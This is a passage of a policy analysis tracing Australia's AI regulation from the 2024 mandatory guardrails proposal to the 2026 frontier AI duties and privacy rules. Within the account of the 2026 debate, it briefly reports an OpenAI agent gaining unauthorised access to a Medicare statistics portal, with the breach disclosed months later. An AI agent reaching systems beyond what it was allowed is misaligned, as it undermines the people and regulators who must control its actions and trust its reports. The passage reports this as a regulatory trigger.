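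AIIA called an AI Act a heavy-handed, "one-size-fits-all" law that could override existing rules. Most of its examples were faults it saw in the EU Act, including a definition of AI that it believed could cover Excel's auto-sum function. Australian drafters could have avoided that definition, and the department had proposed carve-outs to protect existing laws. But the department had not drafted them, so AIIA had no wording to reassure it.

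The Menzies Research Centre, a think tank, rejected the preventive approach itself. It argued that requiring developers to address risks in all foreseeable uses was like banning the development of fast cars because drivers might speed (MRC, 2024). But Australia punishes speeding and also requires new cars to meet safety standards before sale, and the guardrails would have regulated the development of high-risk AI without banning it.

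### What should count as high-risk

Submitters on both sides of the argument about an AI Act found the six high-risk principles unclear. AIIA asked whether a system had to meet one principle, several or all of them. ASIC asked about AI that contributes one significant part of a lending decision but does not make it. ASIC also said self-assessment could miss some risks. If many trading firms use similar models, each firm might reasonably rate its own system as low-risk, even though the systems could destabilise the market by all reacting to the same signal.

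Their solutions differed. AIIA wanted a short list of uses alongside the principles, a high bar based on "imminent harm", and an emphasis on principle (b), which covers health and safety. The imminent-harm test could have excluded the CV-screening tools that the department considered clearly high-risk, because losing a job opportunity is rarely an imminent threat to anyone's safety. *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), by the think tank Per Capita, also proposed a list, but as part of an AI Act enforced by an AI Commissioner. Ai Group preferred principles with clearer examples and graded levels of risk, like Australia's fire danger ratings.

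The Human Technology Institute (2024) proposed a matrix that would weigh several factors, including a system's public benefits. It would have used the human rights listed in the federal Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, because courts and other bodies have spent decades defining them. Under the proposal, developers and deployers could have asked a regulator to review their risk assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission similarly wanted the definition to refer expressly to domestic and international human rights law.

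The Productivity Commission objected to measuring AI against a world without risk. It preferred to compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town with the care available there without it. This is a sensible way to decide whether to allow a system, but it is less useful for deciding whether the guardrails should apply, because the comparison often requires testing the system first, and testing was one of the guardrails.

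### Whether to cover every general-purpose model

ASIC supported applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models because, as the department had argued, nobody could foresee all their uses and harm could spread quickly.

The Productivity Commission drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argued that the government should wait and respond to risks as they emerged, because rules based on hypothetical harms would either miss the real ones or cost too much. It also thought that Australia, which imports most of its technology, should generally follow international rules. Waiting is a poor approach to harms that spread faster than Parliament can legislate, which were ASIC's concern, though it makes sense for harms that a court can later reverse or compensate.

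AIIA opposed treating all general-purpose models as high-risk, citing customer service chatbots and small language models as examples of low-risk uses. It also objected that the EU's computing threshold treats computing power as a measure of risk. Ai Group found the inclusion of general-purpose models "understandable" but wanted clearer indicators, because a model that works across several industries may still have very limited abilities.

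An AI safety group that supported meaningful duties for frontier developers made a related criticism. Its summary, *Mandatory Guardrails*, welcomed the department's attention to catastrophic risks and loss of control. But the group argued that a single set of guardrails for all models, systems, developers and deployers would regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both. A two-tier rule like the EU's could have partly met all of these concerns.

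### Costs, trade secrets and the right to sue

Ai Group expected smaller companies to need consultants or compliance staff, and suggested grants, templates and a phased start. It also noted that the monitoring guardrail would tie a developer and its customer together for longer than a normal sale, which could discourage small firms from building AI. But it thought compliance could help small firms win customers' trust and enter foreign markets. The Australian Academy of Science (2024) supported mandatory guardrails but did not want them to burden research disproportionately.

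The AIIA opposed compulsory third-party audits because AI auditing barely existed as a profession, with no agreed standards for auditors and no body to enforce professional ethics. This is a good reason to phase audits in, but it does not make self-assessment more reliable.

AIIA also argued that publishing training data sources would expose trade secrets without showing whether a model worked well, and that testing the model's outputs would be more informative. Output testing probably is more informative about accuracy and bias. But the union MEAA (2024) warned that creative workers could lose jobs and face worse conditions because of generative AI, and alleged that AI companies' products used its members' work without permission. Output tests do not address that allegation because they cannot reliably show whose work a developer used.

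The Human Technology Institute made the most developed proposals on enforcement. It wanted the law to presume that whoever was responsible for a decision made with AI was legally liable for its effects, unless they could show otherwise. AIIA had criticised the EU's product liability reforms for presuming, in some cases, that a product was defective or had caused the damage. The institute's presumption was narrower because it concerned who was responsible, not whether anything had gone wrong.

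The institute also suggested a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter. Someone who already had grounds to sue could have added a breach of the guardrails to the claim. For example, a woman rejected by biased hiring software could have relied on the employer's failure to follow the guardrails in a discrimination case. To encourage compliance, the institute proposed reducing the liability of organisations that had followed the guardrails in good faith and giving them preference in government procurement.

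## Why the government dropped the guardrails and what it announced in 2026

In November 2024 a Senate inquiry endorsed the most ambitious version of the proposal, Option 3 (the AI Act). The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024) recommended economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI and a list of high-risk uses, including general-purpose models, to supplement the principles. The government replied about 16 months later, after it had dropped the guardrails.

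### From delay to decision

Labor won the May 2025 federal election, but Husic left the ministry and Tim Ayres took over the industry and science portfolios. Startup Daily (2025) reported that the new government had moved away from dedicated AI laws, which were largely Husic's work. Ayres told an industry summit that the government was "going to take our time to work through" questions of AI regulation. He also said that regulation "requires precision and the capacity to meet individual harms". Amendments to particular laws fit that description better than a single set of duties for every sector, though Ayres had not yet ruled out the guardrails.

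The Productivity Commission gave him an economic argument for waiting. According to Dawson (2025), its interim report of 5 August 2025 recommended putting the guardrails on hold until the government had reviewed whether it needed AI-specific regulation as a "last resort". The commission reasoned that AI could raise productivity and that poorly designed rules could discourage businesses from adopting it, so governments should try existing laws first. It wanted proof that those laws could not be made to work, whereas the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had argued in 2024 that the known gaps already justified preventive rules.

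Pollock (2025), in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, reported the estimates behind this advice. The commission expected AI to raise multifactor productivity (output from a given combination of labour and capital) by more than 2.3% over ten years. It expected this to raise labour productivity (output per hour worked) by about 4.3%, or roughly 0.4% a year. It also estimated that AI could add $116 billion in economic activity over the decade. None of these figures measures what the guardrails would have cost. To calculate that, the commission would have needed to estimate how much adoption the guardrails would prevent, and how much they might encourage by making people trust AI more.

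In the terms of reference reprinted in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Treasurer asked for "productivity-enhancing reforms", so the inquiry was likely to examine the costs of regulation closely.

Ayres's public remarks moved in the same direction. On 16 September he urged Australia to "lean in" to AI, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025), an opinion piece that treated the guardrails as already abandoned. On 21 October the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduced the ten voluntary guardrails to six practices covering accountability, impacts, risk management, information sharing, testing and human control.

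The law firm White & Case, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, found it "somewhat surprising" that the department had replaced the voluntary standard after only a year, and thought the change put the mandatory guardrails in doubt. The voluntary and mandatory guardrails had largely shared the same headings, so once the department dropped those headings, there was less reason to expect the mandatory version to follow.

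### The shift abroad

Neither foreign law the department had drawn on went ahead as planned. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the closer model for Option 3, lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The delay became law in July 2026, and some duties will start on 2 December 2027 and the rest on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

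Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety* blamed the Australian pause on a US-led trend towards deregulation. Ayres had said he was watching other governments, so foreign developments probably had some influence, but he had also promised "an Australian approach". The case for alignment certainly weakened, since Australia would have been aligning with a bill that no longer existed and an Act whose main duties were about to be postponed, but the gaps the department had found in Australian law remained.

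### What the National AI Plan put in their place

The government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December 2025. Its approach to regulation had three parts:

- **Existing law.** Established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Each agency and regulator would stay responsible for AI harms in its own field.
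- **Targeted changes.** The government would "introduce targeted laws where needed". Work under way included privacy reform, possible restrictions on "nudify" apps, reviews of health and medical-device regulation, and minor clarifications to consumer law.
- **An AI Safety Institute.** The institute would monitor and test AI, share what it learned, and advise ministers and regulators.

The institute would study "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms to people once a system is in use. It would have no power to punish anyone, and the Australian Government (2026) stated that it "will not be a regulator". IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* put the institute's funding at $29.9 million. The Australian Government (2026) later gave the figure as $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million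 a year, followed by $7.9 million a year. The government had meanwhile scrapped plans for a permanent AI advisory body.

The government decided not to proceed with the guardrails "at this time" (quoted in Dogan Kosterit, 2026, *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*). That wording allowed for reconsidering them later, as did the ministers' promise in the Plan's foreword to refine the Plan as new risks emerged. But the government set no review date and no test for reconsidering the guardrails, so a business could reasonably have stopped preparing for them.

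### The arguments over the Plan

The government argued that existing regulators know their sectors, that most Australian law is technology-neutral so already applies to AI, and that targeted laws can respond faster to specific harms. It also wanted investment. Companies had announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion, and Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) described attracting such investment as one of the Plan's priorities.

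Dogan Kosterit reported that industry had warned in submissions that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation. The Business Council of Australia called the Plan an important step towards seizing the economic opportunity of AI, and the Productivity Commission welcomed the change of course. The commission's final report, which reached the Treasurer eight days after the Plan's release, still advised that technology-specific regulation should be a last resort. The commission noted that the government had committed to using existing laws.

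The department acknowledged in the Plan, however, that companies were often uncertain about their liability under existing law when they adopted AI, and that this slowed responsible innovation. It proposed to explain how current laws apply. This would be cheaper than a new Act and might be enough for a shop that wants to know whether consumer guarantees cover its chatbot, but it would be less useful where the law itself is unsettled.

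*Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from ADM+S, argued that complex, partly autonomous systems make it very hard to attribute liability under existing laws. It also counted at least 21 mandatory or quasi-mandatory state and federal policies on government use of AI. Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. This weakens the commission's 2024 argument about legal certainty, because courts had tested the existing rules but rarely on AI.

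In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch welcomed the Plan's support for stronger regulators, privacy reform and worker participation, but called these "future aspirations rather than concrete commitments". It wanted separate AI legislation that would apply before systems harm people. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (2025), Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called the decision on the guardrails a "major reversal". They conceded that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the Plan's primary goal, so they disagreed with the government partly about that goal.

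### Whether existing law filled the gaps

Goldenfein and colleagues described the government as arguing that existing law was sufficient. The department was more cautious in the Plan, writing that Australia had strong protections against "many risks" and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. The best evidence for its position was a Treasury review, which found that consumer law gives buyers of AI products the same protections as buyers of traditional goods and services.

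That review is little help to a woman whose application is rejected by a biased CV-screening tool, because she did not buy anything. Her case involves all four of the gaps that the department named in 2024:

| Gap named in 2024 | What the Plan offered |
|---|---|
| Unclear accountability | Guidance on how workplace, product liability and other laws apply. No new rule on whether the vendor or the employer answers for the bias. |
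| Lack of transparency | Voluntary advice on labelling AI-generated content. No duty to tell an applicant that software had assessed her. |
| Few rules for how AI is trained | Research by the AI Safety Institute into upstream risks. No general duty on the vendor to check its training data for bias. |
| Weak remedies | Possible reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. No new right to evidence or compensation. |

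Discrimination law would still have applied to the employer, and a regulator with better technical advice might have handled her complaint better. But the Plan offered only intentions and guidance for a case like hers, although the department had identified the gaps more than a year earlier. The government could fairly have argued that the gaps did not require ten guardrails, but it had less basis for suggesting that it had closed them.

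The Australian Government finally answered the Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026. It repeated that established laws would remain the foundation of its approach and proposed no economy-wide AI Act. But it reaffirmed its commitment to legislate a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to have systems in place to prevent a range of online harms.

### The return of mandatory rules

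The Australian Government returned to binding rules in July 2026, at first mainly for data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, it promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. The government also promised that artists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training, and it set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. It expected to legislate the standards early in 2027.

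In August both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which began as an opposition initiative. The committee's questions included whether existing laws were adequate. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, expected the committee to consider further mandatory guardrails for higher-risk uses, although they noted that a single economy-wide framework was already no longer an option.

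The debate then turned to the companies that build the most advanced models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. Albanese said the agent obtained no personal details, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since been made public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

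The breach did not become public until September. The 2024 guardrails would not have required OpenAI to report it to a regulator any sooner. The joint committee raised the delay in a letter to Albanese on 12 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

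The government had commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, though agreeing to consider a law does not commit it to passing one. One recommendation was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers or users intend). Others concerned the criminal law, including a possible offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct.

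### The November announcement

On the same day Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which the government defined as developers of the most technologically advanced models. EconoTimes listed them. The companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models;
3. allow independent evaluation of the models;
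4. report incidents quickly;
5. publish their safety and security frameworks;
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and work with the AI Safety Institute. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presented the package as a response to the Medicare breach. Other incidents had also raised concern, including a string of hacking cases involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

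The government has announced these duties, but they are not law. It promised further work and consultation but published no penalty amounts, estimate of compliance costs or date for a bill. The early 2027 target applies to the Australian Standards for AI, and the government has not said that the frontier duties will follow the same timetable.

The joint committee delivered its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee supported an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The joint committee also wanted a way for creators to be paid when companies train models on their work, and earlier consultation with staff before employers introduce AI tools, but none of these four proposals is law either.

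### Which guardrails came back

The closest matches between the two sets of duties are as follows:

| 2024 guardrail | Closest duty announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishing a safety and security framework |
| 2. Risk management | Managing serious model risks |
| 3. Data and security | Security controls, but nothing on data quality or origin |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Independent evaluation, in part |
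| 5. Human oversight | None |
| 6. Informing people | None |
| 7. Challenges to decisions | None |
| 8. Supply-chain information | None, although published frameworks may help customers |
| 9. Records | None |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Independent evaluation, in part |

The three guardrails that dealt most directly with people affected by AI decisions (5, 6 and 7) have no counterpart in the November duties, which concern the safety and security of the model and apply to far fewer organisations. The vendor of a CV-screening tool would have no duties unless it also built a frontier model, and an employer using the tool would have none. If the vendor had built its tool on a frontier model, the model's developer would be covered, but only a generous reading of "serious model risks" would include biased shortlisting.

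The new proposal is stronger on incidents, because frontier companies would have to report them to the government. An employer that discovers bias in its hiring software would still not have to report it.

Independent evaluation could be stronger or weaker than the old conformity assessment. The new duty appears to rule out self-assessment, which the department left open in 2024. But the old assessment would have come before a system went on the market, and the government has not said whether evaluators would see a frontier model before release, or whether a bad result could stop the release.

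The legal design resembles a small version of Option 3, with its own dedicated legislation and regulator. It also partly resolves ASIC's question about overseas developers, since Xinhua reported that the standards would apply to all frontier companies "operating in Australia". That should cover a foreign company that sells Australian customers access to its model. It is less clear whether it covers a company that only releases a model online that Australians then download.

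### Automated decisions under privacy law

The Australian Government explained in April that, from 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require the organisations it regulates to include information in their privacy policies about substantially automated decisions that affect a person's rights or interests. A policy must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used to make them. Parliament passed this transparency requirement in 2024, separately from the guardrails.

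For the rejected job applicant, this is a partial substitute for guardrail 6. If the Act covers the employer and the employer's tool rejects people with little human involvement, the privacy policy should disclose this type of decision, but she would have to look for it. Guardrail 6 would have required the employer to tell her, even if AI only informed a recruiter's decision.

She will not learn from the policy why the tool rejected her. A 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed a right to request meaningful information about how substantially automated decisions are made. The government is considering it as part of a framework for decisions in government services, and that framework would not help someone turned down by a private employer.
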